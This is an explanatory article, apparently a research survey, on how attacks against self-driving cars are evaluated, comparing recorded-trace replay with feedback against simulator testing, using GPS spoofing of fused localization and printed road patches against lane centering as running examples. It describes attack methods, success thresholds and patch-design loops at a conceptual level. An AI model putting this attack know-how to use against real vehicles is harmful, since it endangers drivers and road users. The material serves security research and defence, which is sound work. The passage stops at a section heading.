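# Trace-based and simulation-based evaluation of attacks on autonomous driving systems

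## What an evaluation of an attack on a self-driving car has to show

An autonomous driving system is the sensors and software that steer, brake and accelerate a vehicle with little or no help from a person. Engineers grade these systems from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). At Level 2, which carmakers sell in large numbers, the system steers and controls the speed while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Level 4 cars, such as robotaxis, need no driver within the areas and conditions they were designed for.

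Security researchers try to mislead autonomous driving systems to find their weaknesses before somebody else does. Most of the attacks they study change what the car's sensors receive, such as a false satellite signal or a pattern printed on a road sign, rather than breaking into its computer. The researchers then have to show what the attack does to a moving vehicle. Testing it on a real car is the obvious way, but that is expensive and sometimes dangerous. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a survey in the security field), Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) estimate that a suitable research vehicle costs about $250,000, not including the test site.

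Research groups therefore mostly use a substitute. One method starts from a trace, a time-stamped recording of a vehicle's sensor data or of a module's inputs from a real drive. In trace replay with control feedback, researchers feed the trace to the driving software while altering the recording to reflect the steering the software commands. In simulator evaluation, they run the driving software in a virtual world that generates sensor data and moves the car as the software commands.

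### The driving software as a chain

Most driving software consists of modules that pass results to one another. The car collects data with cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), a satellite-positioning receiver and an inertial unit that measures acceleration and rotation. Localization uses some of these readings to estimate where the car is on a map, and perception uses them to detect what is around it, such as other vehicles, pedestrians, lane lines and traffic lights. Prediction estimates where the detected objects will be in the near future. Planning uses the car's position and these predictions to compute a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Some systems, called end-to-end, replace part or all of this sequence with a learned model that maps sensor readings directly to driving decisions.

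An error near the start of the chain can affect every later stage. If localization places the car half a metre to the right of the lane centre when it is actually on the centre, control steers left to compensate, and the car ends up about half a metre to the left. In Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, the steering controller makes such corrections 100 times a second.

The chain is also a loop, because a steering command moves the car and the sensors then take their next readings from a different place. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes this effect in a camera-based lane-keeping system. If an attack shifts the detected lane to the right in one frame, the software steers right, and the next frame shows more of the road on the right. How well the attack works in later frames therefore depends on how well it worked in earlier ones.

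In the system that Sato and colleagues studied, the steering angle can change by at most 0.25 degrees in each 10-millisecond control step, or 1.25 degrees before the next camera frame arrives. At 45 miles per hour, that moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres, so an attack that completely fools the lane detector for only one frame has almost no effect. To push the car out of its lane, the attack has to keep working over many frames, and the car's own motion changes each of them. A recording from an undisturbed drive doesn't contain these changed frames.

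### Levels, loops, realism and fidelity

Component-level evaluation measures an attack's effect on the output of one module, such as the share of frames in which a detector misses a stop sign or the error in a position estimate. System-level evaluation measures how the whole vehicle drives under attack, such as whether it collides, leaves its lane or runs the stop sign.

A second distinction is whether the software's decisions change what it sees next, as they do in a closed-loop test but not in an open-loop one. *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on end-to-end driving systems, also uses "system level" for running the whole software on a recorded dataset and comparing the result with an expert driver's path. That test is open loop, so it shows how the software would have steered at each recorded moment but not where the car would have ended up. Shen and colleagues used the term more strictly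 in the 2022 survey, requiring both the full software and a closed loop.

In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a mapping of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) use "realism" for a broad resemblance to real observations, scenarios or behaviour, and "fidelity" for how accurately a model reproduces selected properties of the thing it models. A virtual street may be realistic because it looks like a photograph, while the tyre model has low fidelity with respect to friction. Calling a simulator "high-fidelity" therefore makes little sense without naming the property. The reality gap is the difference between a simulated or synthetic result and its real counterpart.

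This gap can make a test's result wrong in two ways. A simulator more benign than the real world produces false confidence, because the test misses a failure that would occur on the road. A simulator can also produce a false alarm, a failure that would not occur on the road, and engineers then work on fixing a quirk of the simulator. In research on attacks, a false alarm is an attack that crashes the virtual car but would leave a real one unharmed. False confidence arises when an attack fails in the test but would work on the road, or when a defence looks sound but is not. A paper that introduces an attack will tend to report that it works, so the error to look for there is a false alarm. In a paper on a defence, it is more often false confidence.

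Using real data does not prevent either error. A test that runs one module on frames from a recorded drive can count an attack as a success even when the rest of the car would have kept it from affecting the driving.

### From a fooled module to a dangerous car

An error in object detection can be stopped at several points before it changes how the car drives. A detector may miss an object so far away that the car does not need to brake for it yet. Another sensor may still register the object, and the software may give that sensor more weight. Object tracking, which links detections from frame to frame, can also hide the error. A tracker keeps an object on its list for some time after the detector has lost it, because detectors occasionally drop objects in ordinary driving. In their 2022 survey, Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack aimed only at camera object detection can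 succeed in up to 98% of cases at the component level and still not affect the tracking result.

They also rebuilt three published attacks that hide stop signs from a camera in a simulator, with a driving pipeline that included detection, tracking, planning and control. A simulated car approached a sign at five speeds from 10 to 30 miles per hour, in three kinds of light and three kinds of weather, for a total of 45 combinations. All three attacks were very effective against the detector, much as their inventors had reported, but two never caused the car to commit a violation, and the third did so only at 10 miles per hour. Tracking explains most of this. The attacks were strongest at close range, and by then the tracker had already recorded the sign, so the car still stopped. At 10 miles per hour, the third attack suppressed detection for enough consecutive frames that the tracker dropped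 the sign.

The experiment took place in a simulator, and the tracker ran with only one set of recommended parameters. A tracker that drops undetected objects sooner would presumably give the attacks a better chance. Still, a later measurement study, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), had a similar result. It covered three attacks that hide objects and four popular detectors, and concluded that limitations in the design of the earlier attacks kept them from having a strong effect on the vehicle.

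Safeguards other than tracking can also keep a misled model from misdirecting the car. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on three complete driving programs that research teams had entered in a public competition based on CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Without changing the programs' code, they tried to make the car stop or steer wrongly. The stopping attacks often carried over from one program to another. Wrong steering was harder to produce because some of the programs pass the model's output through a separate steering controller, and some override it with the direction of the next GPS waypoint when the two disagree by too much. As far as Wong and colleagues know, no commercial car runs these programs, so the result is evidence about how such safeguards work, not about any particular product.

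The chain can also make an attack more dangerous. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones, describe an attacker who feeds false returns to a car's lidar to make it brake hard for a vehicle that does not exist. Placing the phantom directly in front of the car, within about five metres, is difficult against modern sensors. A phantom at medium range is easier, and if it moves and persists over several frames, the tracker accepts it, the prediction module extends its movement into the car's path, and the planner brakes. Someone who tested only how close a phantom could be before the detector rejected it might call the car safe. Zhang and colleagues describe their analysis as qualitative, and it is a reasoned diagram, not a measurement. But it does mean that a component-level success rate is neither an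 upper nor a lower bound on the danger.

Researchers have known this for some time, but for years most of them tested only the component. The 2022 survey covers 53 papers, most of them from 2017 to 2021. Some papers deal with more than one component, so the survey's tables hold 63 entries, 54 for attacks and 9 for defences. Of these entries, 90.5% included a component-level test and 25.4% (16 of 63) included a system-level test. The other 74.6% had only a component-level test. For camera object detection, the most studied target, the system-level share was 7.4%. Shen and colleagues put that share at 100% in research on attacks against drones and 94% in research on speech and speaker recognition. System-level tests are probably more common for drones because a drone costs far less than a car and does less damage when it falls.

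Those percentages describe the field as of early 2022, and newer surveys count different things. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) started with 9,748 search results, narrowed them to 1,125 by venue, and ended with 21 papers they judged highly relevant to system-level attacks. This suggests that such work was still scarce, but it doesn't give system-level work as a share of attack research, because many of the search results were not about attacks on cars. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception and found that a majority tested in simulation or on datasets, while only a subset ran physical trials. This classifies the studies by where they ran their tests, not by what they measured. Both a simulator run and a physical trial, such as filming a doctored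 sign, can stop at the detector's output.

### Two running examples

*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) presents FusionRipper, an attack on the fused localization of Level 4 cars. Fused localization estimates the car's position by combining satellite positioning, inertial sensors, and laser scans matched against a stored map, and engineers generally believed that it could withstand a false satellite signal. The attacker transmits such a signal (spoofing) to produce a large lateral deviation, the sideways distance between the car and the path it should follow. The goal is either to drive the car off the road, which takes a deviation of 0.895 metres on a local road and 1.945 metres on a highway, or to put it on the wrong side of the road, which takes 2.405 and 2.855 metres. The team calculated these thresholds from common widths of vehicles, lanes and road shoulders. Their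 main target was the localization module of Baidu's Apollo, and the smallest threshold is more than sixteen times the 0.054-metre error that Baidu's engineers had reported for it.

Dirty Road Patch, the attack in Sato and colleagues' paper, targets automated lane centering, a Level 2 function that uses a front camera to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The attacker puts a printed patch on the road surface to make the car leave its lane. Because a Level 2 car has a driver, this must happen before the driver can react. The car must therefore deviate sideways by 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road in under 2.5 seconds, a commonly used figure for the average driver's reaction time to a road hazard. These distances are shorter than FusionRipper's because they mark the edge of the lane rather than the edge of the pavement. A car that drifted half a metre in two seconds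 on a local road would count as a success for the patch and a failure for FusionRipper, so the two attacks' success rates are not directly comparable.

### The trade-off between replay and simulation

Both thresholds concern the vehicle, so both need a system-level test. In most of their experiments, Shen and colleagues measured only the output of the localization module and assumed that the physical car would deviate by the same amount in the opposite direction. They then checked this assumption with the steering controller running, once by replaying a recorded trace with the car's reactions added and once in a driving simulator. They used both methods because of a trade-off between them.

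The advantage of replay is that a recorded trace contains real sensor noise. This is essential for FusionRipper, because the weakness it exploits appears mainly when noise and inaccurate readings leave the fusion algorithm uncertain about its own estimate. However, replay models the effects of an attack only crudely. The version that Shen and colleagues implemented did not model the friction between tyres and road or how the raw lidar scan would look from the car's new position, and they warned that this may limit the accuracy of the altered trace. A simulator has more advanced models of sensors and vehicle motion, and it generates raw sensor data as the car moves. But simulators lacked realistic noise, according to the same paper. Shen and colleagues partly made up for this by adding random errors to each simulated laser point, with a size taken from the sensor's datasheet.

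This is a sensible reason for running two tests instead of one, but it is not a measured result. The team ran no road trials, because of the cost and the legal restrictions on satellite spoofing, so it could not compare either method with a real vehicle. The two tests also used different software: the replay ran version 2.5 of Apollo without its perception module, and the simulation ran the complete version 5.0. If their results had disagreed, the software could have been part of the reason.

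The claim may also depend on the attack. For FusionRipper, the replay has to alter a position estimate and some inertial readings, which is a modest change to the data. A road patch requires altering whole camera images, and the errors from doing this crudely could outweigh the benefit of real noise. The trade-off could also weaken if either method improved on its 2020 version, for example if a simulator had a good noise model or a replay could render what the camera would have seen from the car's new position.

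## Replaying recorded sensor data with the car's reactions added

The simplest way to test an attack on a recorded drive is plain replay. Researchers add the attack to the recorded data and feed the result to the driving software, but the recording continues along the car's original path whatever the software decides.

### What plain replay misses

Plain replay can test more than a single module. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021) altered recorded stereo camera images and passed them to two 3D object detectors. A motion planner then computed a path around the detected objects. The team counted how often the planner found a path, how often that path led to a collision, and how often it took the car safely to its goal. The loss of detection precision was a poor predictor of the loss of safety, partly because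 attacks that change every pixel slightly often made the detectors report non-existent objects at the roadside. These false detections lowered precision but hardly affected the driving.

A detector's score alone could not have shown this, but the test is still open loop, so it can't show whether the car would have corrected a dangerous path a moment later.

Plain replay can overstate the effect of an attack, such as one that shifts the detected lane 20 centimetres to the right in every frame. Every recorded image still comes from the middle of the lane, so the software keeps steering right for as long as the recording lasts. A researcher who added up the steering commands would conclude that the car leaves the road. A real car would move 20 centimetres to the right, where the detector would place it in the middle of the lane. The software would then steer straight, and the car would stay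 in its lane. Plain replay can also understate an attack that has little effect on a centred car but a growing effect on one that has started to drift.

*ReSim* (2025), a paper on a model that generates driving video, also criticizes tests against pre-recorded paths for overlooking errors that accumulate over longer drives. The attack study *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore uses both open-loop and closed-loop measures. The open-loop measures capture the deviation in a single prediction, and the closed-loop measures, such as the share of a route that the car completes, capture the accumulated effect.

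Plain replay is still in use. *UniAda* (2026) tests an attack on three end-to-end driving models with frames from seven recorded real-world videos. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) uses a camouflage pattern to shift the position at which the software detects another vehicle, and tests this on 220 scenarios from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. It counts an attack as successful if the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared or harder within three attacked frames. The missing feedback probably matters little in such a short test, because a car that has just begun to brake is still close to its recorded position, but it matters more for attacks that have to last. According to *AD²*, closed-loop evaluation was still rare in research on attacks against driving systems in early 2026.

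### Feedback on the measured position

The car's reactions are easier to add for FusionRipper, the attack on fused localization, because Apollo's fusion algorithm does not process raw laser scans. A separate program matches each scan against a stored map and sends the algorithm the resulting position five times a second. To represent a car that has moved 10 centimetres to the left, a researcher can simply shift this position by 10 centimetres instead of generating a new scan.

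Shen and colleagues began with plain replay, feeding the fusion algorithm false satellite positions together with the recorded lidar-based positions and inertial readings. An attack succeeded if the algorithm's output strayed from its unattacked output by more than the required distance. Each satellite reading in a trace served as a possible starting point, and the success rate is the share of starting points from which the attack succeeded. They used six traces, one from Baidu and five from KAIST Complex Urban, a research dataset. When the attack could last two minutes, every trace had at least one attack setting that succeeded from at least 97% of starting points for the off-road goal, and at least one that succeeded from at least 91.3% for the wrong-way goal.

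The test with feedback used only Baidu's trace, a drive of just over four minutes in Sunnyvale, California. The KAIST data came without the detailed map that the lidar matching needs, so for those five traces the team had assumed a matching program that always returns the true position. On Baidu's trace, one round of feedback works as follows:

1. The fusion algorithm combines the false satellite position with the lidar-based position and the inertial readings. It outputs a position, for example 10 centimetres to the right of the lane centre.
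2. Apollo's steering controller compares this output with the lane centre and computes a steering angle that would bring the car back, in this case to the left.
3. Simple motion equations turn the steering angle into a sideways movement of the car and a change in its heading rate, which is how fast the car turns.
4. The team's program adds the sideways movement to the recorded lidar-based position and the change in heading rate to the recorded inertial readings.
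5. The fusion algorithm receives the altered readings with the next false satellite position, and the round starts again.

The position and the inertial readings have to change together. If only the position changed, the inertial sensors would show the car driving straight while the lidar matching showed it sliding sideways, and the fusion algorithm might discard the lidar-based position as an outlier. Shen and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of recorded data, because it is hard to alter one sensor's readings without contradicting the others.

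With feedback, the attack succeeded from 97.0% of the starting points for the off-road goal and 93.9% for the wrong-way goal. Tests of the fusion algorithm alone on the same trace had given 98.0% and 97.0%. The team suggests the small drop may come from run-time randomness, because Apollo feeds sensor data to the localization module through several parallel threads.

That may be right, but the experiment can't confirm it. The test with feedback added the car's reactions and also ran more of Apollo, and either change could have lowered the success rate. Running the same Apollo modules with the feedback off would have shown how much each change contributed. The differences are also small. Satellite readings arrive once a second and the recording lasts 257 seconds, so one percentage point is fewer than three starting points, all from the same short drive.

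Both pairs of figures are also best-case results, because the team used the attack setting that had worked best on this same recording. In a separate plain-replay experiment on the KAIST traces, they chose the setting on four traces and tested it on the fifth, and the average success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%.

The way the fusion algorithm works is another reason to give limited weight to the close agreement between the tests with and without feedback. The algorithm is a Kalman filter, which corrects its estimate by a fraction of the difference between each new measurement and the estimate. If the car moves 20 centimetres to the left, the lidar-based position moves with it, and so does the false satellite position, because the attacker sets it relative to the car's true position. The estimate follows, so the differences between the measurements and the estimate stay roughly the same. The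 error in the estimate should therefore develop much as it did in plain replay, although the real car now leaves the lane centre while the estimate stays near it.

The result supports the assumption that Apollo's controller turns a false position into a real deviation of about the same size. But a different kind of replay would be needed to find out whether leaving the lane changes the attack's chance of success. Lidar matching might, for instance, give less certain position estimates when the car is half off the road. Shen and colleagues altered the recorded lidar-based positions but describe no change to the uncertainty values recorded with them.

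### Feedback on the camera image

Replaying the road patch attack takes more work because whole camera images have to be altered. Sato and colleagues tested the attack on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install in more than 80 car models. They combined a motion model with a geometric transformation of the recorded images. They credit the idea to Google Street View, which produces a full range of views from a limited number of photographs.

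In their notation, $I_t$ is the recorded camera image at frame $t$ and $P$ is the image of the patch. The state of the car is $S_t = [x_t, y_t, \beta_t, v_t]$, where $x_t$ and $y_t$ give its position, $\beta_t$ its heading and $v_t$ its speed. The superscript $o$ marks the original drive and $a$ the attacked one. Both drives start from the same state, so $S^a_1 = S^o_1$. For each frame, the procedure is:

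1. Project the camera image onto the ground plane, as if from directly above. The result is the bird's-eye view $V_t = \mathrm{BEV}(I_t)$.
2. Place the patch in it: $\hat V_t = \Lambda(V_t, P)$. The number of pixels per metre determines the position and size, so that the patch stays at the same spot on the road as the car approaches.
3. Calculate the attacked car's state from its previous state and the last steering decision $\tau_{t-1}$ with the motion model: $S^a_t = \mathrm{MM}(S^a_{t-1}, \tau_{t-1})$.
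4. Subtract the recorded state: $\delta_t = S^a_t - S^o_t$. This is how far the attacked car has departed from the recorded drive.
5. Shift and rotate the bird's-eye view by that difference: $\hat V^a_t = T(\hat V_t, \delta_t)$.
6. Project the result back to the driver's view, $\hat I^a_t = \mathrm{BEV}^{-1}(\hat V^a_t)$, and cut out the region that the lane detector uses, $X^a_t = \mathrm{ROI}(\hat I^a_t)$.
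7. Run the lane-centering software on the cut-out to get the next steering decision, $\tau_t = \mathrm{ALC}(X^a_t, S^a_t)$, which goes into step 3 for the following frame.

For example, if the attacked car is 30 centimetres to the right of the recorded path, step 5 moves the whole road surface 30 centimetres to the left. This leaves blank areas at the edge of the image and distorts parts of it, but the detector uses only a central region. Sato and colleagues show that this region is still complete in a view shifted by one metre and rotated by ten degrees.

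The procedure also needs only one ordinary drive along the road. Designing a patch takes many rounds of adjustment, typically thousands for attacks of this kind, and each round needs a new set of attacked images. Driving a real car for every round would be impractical, and a simulator would first need a detailed three-dimensional model of the road.

The team took 40 ten-second clips, half from highways and half from local roads, from comma2k19, a dataset with over 33 hours of human driving between San Jose and San Francisco. They tested one attack to the left and one to the right in each clip, for a total of 80 scenarios, under three limits on how conspicuous the patch could be. The attack succeeded in 97.5% of the scenarios under the strictest limit and in all of them under the other two. Successful attacks took an average of between 0.886 and 0.903 seconds, far below the 2.5 seconds the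 team allowed for a driver to react.

The team used the same replay procedure to design the patches and to produce these figures, so a patch could in principle exploit an error in the motion model or the projection that would not affect a real car. They partly tested for this by disturbing the car's position at every control step and by starting it from 27 different positions. The success rate stayed at 95% or higher, even when the positions differed by one metre on average from those assumed in the patch's design. The attack is therefore unlikely to depend on one precisely predicted path, but these tests did not check the projection, which was the same in design and evaluation.

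Sato and colleagues also measured what an attacker loses by ignoring the feedback. They designed a second set of patches on single frames, using random shifts and viewing angles instead of the movements that the steering would cause, and tested them in the same replay. At 36 metres long, these patches succeeded in 50% of the scenarios, compared with 100% for the patches designed with feedback. At 12 metres, they never succeeded, while the patches designed with feedback succeeded in 66.25%. The comparison somewhat favours the patches designed with feedback, because they were designed in the same replay used to test them, but a gap this large is hard to explain by that alone. A researcher who tested only single-frame patches would have concluded that short patches are harmless.

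### Judging lane detectors by where the car ends up

The same replay can compare lane detectors. Researchers usually score these by the rules of the 2017 TuSimple Lane Detection Challenge. Accuracy is the share of sampled points on a lane line that the detector places within 20 pixels of the true line. The F1 score combines the share of detected lines that are correct with the share of real lines that are detected, and a line counts as correct if its accuracy is above 0.85. Neither score accounts for how the car would drive. An error of 25 pixels lowers the accuracy even if the detected lines run parallel to the real ones and the car could still follow its lane. A mistake on the neighbouring lane's far line lowers the scores as much as a mistake on a line of the car's own lane.

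Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, connected four detectors of different designs to openpilot's steering controller and replayed 20 highway recordings with feedback, attacking each to the left and to the right. LaneATT, the most accurate detector on ordinary images (94%), was the most vulnerable in the replay. A line drawn on the road pushed the car out of its lane in 95% of the scenarios. The same attack succeeded in 48% of the scenarios against PolyLaneNet, which was the least accurate detector (72%) and the least vulnerable. Sato and Chen point out that a bias towards straight lines may partly explain PolyLaneNet's result, since highways are mostly straight.

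The study also replayed the recordings without any attack. Depending on the detector, the simulated car strayed more than 0.735 metres from the human driver's path in one to six of the 20 recordings (5% to 30%). Sato and Chen attribute this to errors in the motion model and to human drivers who do not keep to the middle of the lane. They therefore measured each attack by the distance between the simulated paths with and without it. Comparing the attacked path with the human driver's would have counted some of the replay's own errors as effects of the attack.

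A year later, Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, turned the method into two metrics. The End-to-End Lateral Deviation (E2E-LD) is the largest distance between the car and the lane centre during a replay with feedback:

$$\text{E2E-LD} = \max_{t \le T_E} |L_t - C_t|$$

Here $L_t$ is the car's sideways position, $C_t$ is that of the lane centre, and $T_E$ is the length of the test, set to 20 frames, or one second. A lower value is better.

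Because E2E-LD needs a new image for every step, it is too slow to compute while a detector is being trained. The Per-Frame Simulated Lateral Deviation (PSLD) approximates it from one image:

$$\text{PSLD} = \frac{1}{T_p} \max_{1 \le t \le T_p} |\tilde L_t - C_t|$$

The detector processes only the current frame, and the simulated car steers according to its output. For the remaining steps the car follows the true lane centre without using any images, and $\tilde L_t$ is its sideways position. The metric therefore measures how far a single detection pushes the car off course.

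Sato and Chen computed the metrics for four detectors on 100 one-second clips, in which they had marked the lane lines by hand, with and without a road patch. For each detector they then calculated how strongly each score correlates with E2E-LD across the clips. A correlation of 1 or −1 means that one value determines the other exactly, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. The ranges cover the four detectors:

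| Score | Correlation with E2E-LD, no attack | Correlation with E2E-LD, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.65 to −0.57 | −0.27 to 0.08 |
| F1 score | −0.60 to −0.55 | −0.28 to −0.06 |
| PSLD | 0.38 to 0.93 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Sato and Chen interpret the negative correlations without attack as evidence that recent gains in accuracy may have made detectors worse for driving. They seem to have read the sign the wrong way round. E2E-LD is a distance from the lane centre, so a negative correlation means that the car stayed closer to the centre in the clips where the detector was more accurate, as one would want from an accuracy score. Two other measures in the paper are consistent with this. Both are average distances between the detected and true lane lines, so lower is better for them too, and both correlate positively with E2E-LD.

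The results under attack do support the paper's broader point. Only three of the eight correlations for accuracy and F1 are statistically significant, and all of them are weak, so these scores are of little use for predicting how far an attacked car will drift. SCNN, the most accurate detector, let the car drift 0.48 metres on average under attack, while the less accurate PolyLaneNet let it drift 0.38 metres. After Sato and Chen trained all four detectors further on images from comma2k19, that order narrowly reversed, to 0.52 metres for SCNN and 0.54 for PolyLaneNet. The correlations under attack remained close to zero.

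The high correlations for PSLD under attack also need qualification. Sato and Chen calculated it from frames that the full replay had already altered to fit the attacked path, so PSLD did not remove the need for the replay in this case. It also shares its motion model and controller with E2E-LD. Without attack, where PSLD used the original frames, the correlation was above 0.9 for one detector and between 0.38 and 0.54 for the other three.

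*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) still grades lane detectors by the older accuracy and F1 scores, but adds closed-loop runs with openpilot in the CARLA simulator.

### Limits that come from the recording

Feedback changes where the car is, but the rest of the recorded world stays as it was. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) describe this limit from their work at comma.ai, the company that develops openpilot, where they used shifted recordings to train a driving model. They note that if the simulated car swerves towards a neighbouring car, the recorded neighbour drives on as before, whereas a real driver might react.

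Other drivers in a recording do not react to the attacked car, which can distort the result either way. A real driver might make room and prevent a crash, or brake in alarm and cause one. Sato and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing only clips with at least five to nine seconds of clear road ahead. Shen and colleagues left out the perception module because Apollo relies on localization to detect that the car is leaving the road, so their replay did not account for other vehicles. Both replays can therefore show that an attack makes the car leave its lane, but not what the car would then hit.

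The replay also works only near the recorded path. Goff and colleagues typically keep the shift below four metres, because errors in the image grow with distance. The lane departures in the road patch study, 0.285 and 0.735 metres, are well within this limit. FusionRipper's largest threshold, 2.855 metres, would be much closer to it, but Shen and colleagues did not need camera images. Their method has no such obvious limit, since any number can be added to a recorded position. This does not make it more accurate, and errors are harder to notice because a position three metres from the recorded one looks as plausible as any other, whereas an image shifted too far is visibly distorted.

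Speed is more tightly constrained than sideways movement. A car that drives one metre per second slower than the recorded car is four metres behind it after four seconds, and Goff and colleagues call the limit especially restrictive for movement along the road. In the road patch study, the car always drove at the speed limit, and Sato and Chen used the recorded speed. Setting the speed this way is reasonable for attacks on steering, but it rules out most attacks that aim to make the car brake, at least with this kind of image shifting. A car braking at 3 metres per second squared, the success threshold in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, falls four metres behind its recorded position in about 1.6 seconds.

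Finally, the recording fixes the road, weather and light. Researchers can choose among recordings, but they can't replay the same drive in the rain or add a junction.

### Earlier and current uses

Shifting recorded images to match a car's steering predates the attacks described here. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) used it at NVIDIA to test DAVE-2, a neural network that turns front-camera images directly into steering commands. They wanted to know whether the network drove well enough for a road test, and were not studying attacks.

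The NVIDIA team's simulator took video from a human-driven car and shifted the first frame to correct for the driver's distance from the lane centre. The network returned a steering command for this image. A motion model combined the command with the human driver's recorded steering to calculate the virtual car's new position and heading. The simulator then shifted the next frame to match, and the process repeated. Sato and colleagues later used essentially the same loop. One difference is that the NVIDIA team marked the lane centre in every frame by hand, which corrects for the uneven human driving that affected Sato and Chen's replays. To shift an image, the simulator treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away.

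When the virtual car was more than one metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back on the marked centre line. The team assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds and calculated the network's autonomy as

$$\text{autonomy} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{interventions} \times 6\text{ s}}{\text{elapsed time}}\right) \times 100$$

For example, ten interventions in 600 seconds give an autonomy of 90%. The reset kept the images within a range where the shifting still worked, but it would not suit a study of an attack such as FusionRipper, whose wrong-way goal requires a deviation of well over one metre.

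The test recordings covered about 100 miles in New Jersey, or three hours of driving. In the road test that followed, the network steered about 98% of the time on a typical trip, not counting lane changes and turns. The paper gives no autonomy figure from the simulator, so it doesn't show how well the replay predicted the road test.

NVIDIA also trained on shifted images, so that the network learned to return to the lane centre after a mistake. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a review of the project, describes how the team transformed camera images to represent arbitrary shifts of the car. In 2025, Goff and colleagues at comma.ai extended this approach by estimating the depth of each point in the image, instead of assuming flat ground, and filling in areas that were hidden from the recorded position. They trained a driving model this way and deployed it in a real driver-assistance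 system. They also found that the model learned to predict its next action from the image errors, which depend on how far the car is from the recorded path, and they regard this as a form of cheating. In an attack evaluation, a model trained on shifted images may similarly react to the shifting as well as to the attack.

By 2026, some researchers were letting the software drive through a three-dimensional scene built from the recording. *Cam2Sim* (2026) has two modes. In trajectory replay, the car follows its recorded path frame by frame so that researchers can compare the rendered images with the originals. In closed-loop mode, the driving software steers. The tool currently supports one driving model, DAVE-2, the network that NVIDIA tested on shifted video ten years earlier. *Lao Siji* (2026) similarly adapts openpilot, the target of the road patch attack, to closed-loop driving in neurally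 reconstructed scenes. Neither is a study of attacks. The closed-loop tests in the 2026 attack and robustness papers discussed above, including *AD²*, run in CARLA, not on altered recordings.

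## Running the attack in a driving simulator

A simulator generates the entire scene in software, so researchers can set the road, the weather and the other traffic. Attack researchers have mainly used LGSVL, developed by the electronics company LG, and CARLA. Both run on video-game engines (Unity for LGSVL and Unreal Engine for CARLA), which can draw a three-dimensional world from any viewpoint and calculate how its objects move and collide.

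### One step of the simulation

A simulator moves time forward in short steps. In each step:

1. The simulator advances its world by a fixed amount of simulated time. Other vehicles and pedestrians move, and traffic lights change.
2. It calculates what the sensors would register from the car's current position, for example by rendering a camera image.
3. The driving software receives these data and computes steering, throttle and brake commands.
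4. The simulator's physics engine works out how the car moves in response, including effects such as the grip between tyres and road.
5. The next step begins with the car in its new position.

A program called a bridge carries sensor data to the driving software and its commands back to the simulator. LGSVL came with bridges to Apollo and to Autoware, another open-source driving system, but not to openpilot, so the team that designed the road patch had to write one. The team changed openpilot to accept images from LGSVL instead of its own camera. openpilot steered, while a simple separate controller kept the speed constant.

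On the road, openpilot receives 20 camera images a second and runs its steering control 100 times a second. LGSVL also could not render and send images fast enough to keep up in real time, so the team switched off the timer that normally starts each round of control and had each new image start five rounds instead. LGSVL applied each steering decision for 0.01 seconds of simulated time, so the car received as many decisions per simulated second as it would on the road, however long the computer took.

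The length of a simulator's time step also limits what a test can show. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to divide tests between simple and detailed simulators, ran CARLA in steps of 0.15 seconds. A car at 65 miles per hour travels more than four metres in one step. Steps of that length may be good enough for testing whether a car brakes for a pedestrian, but the road patch takes about a second to work, which is only six or seven steps.

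### Where the attack enters the loop

*PASS* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) presents a platform for testing attacks. It combines LGSVL with a choice of driving software, a bridge, ready-made scenarios and a library of measures such as collision rate. Researchers add their attack as a plug-in, which can enter the loop in three places.

A physical-world plug-in puts an object, such as a doctored stop sign, into the virtual scene. The simulator renders it like everything else, so distance and viewing angle affect what the camera receives. CARLA has offered a similar route since release 0.9.13 (2021), which lets researchers change the surface of any object while a simulation is running.

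A sensor plug-in changes data as they cross the bridge. FusionRipper's false satellite positions enter the loop at a similar point, between the receiver and the localization module. An internal plug-in replaces one of the driving software's AI components.

The later an attack enters the pipeline, the more the evaluator has to assume. An evaluator who sends a false position over the bridge assumes that the attacker's transmitter can produce that reading in a moving car, and one who alters a component directly assumes that the attack on that component works.

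A test run in a simulator is not necessarily system-level. Cornelius, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Talk Proposal*, suggested using CARLA to shorten the cycle of designing, printing and testing patterns that fool object detectors. When they transferred a T-shirt pattern to a virtual pedestrian, it fooled the detector only from a limited set of camera positions. Lan, Choong and colleagues (2024), in *Demo*, introduced a toolkit that renders altered traffic signs in CARLA in different weather. The toolkit also tests only the object detector, so it doesn't show whether the car would have stopped.

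In two security competitions, which drew more than 100 teams in 2020 and 2021, Hu and colleagues showed that fooling a detector does not always cause a crash. In one challenge, the teams designed a pattern for the side of a truck to make a simulated car crash into it. One pattern fooled the detector with a success rate of over 60%, but the tracker kept the truck on its list and the car did not crash. Only a few entries suppressed detection long enough to cause a collision.

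### FusionRipper with the complete driving software

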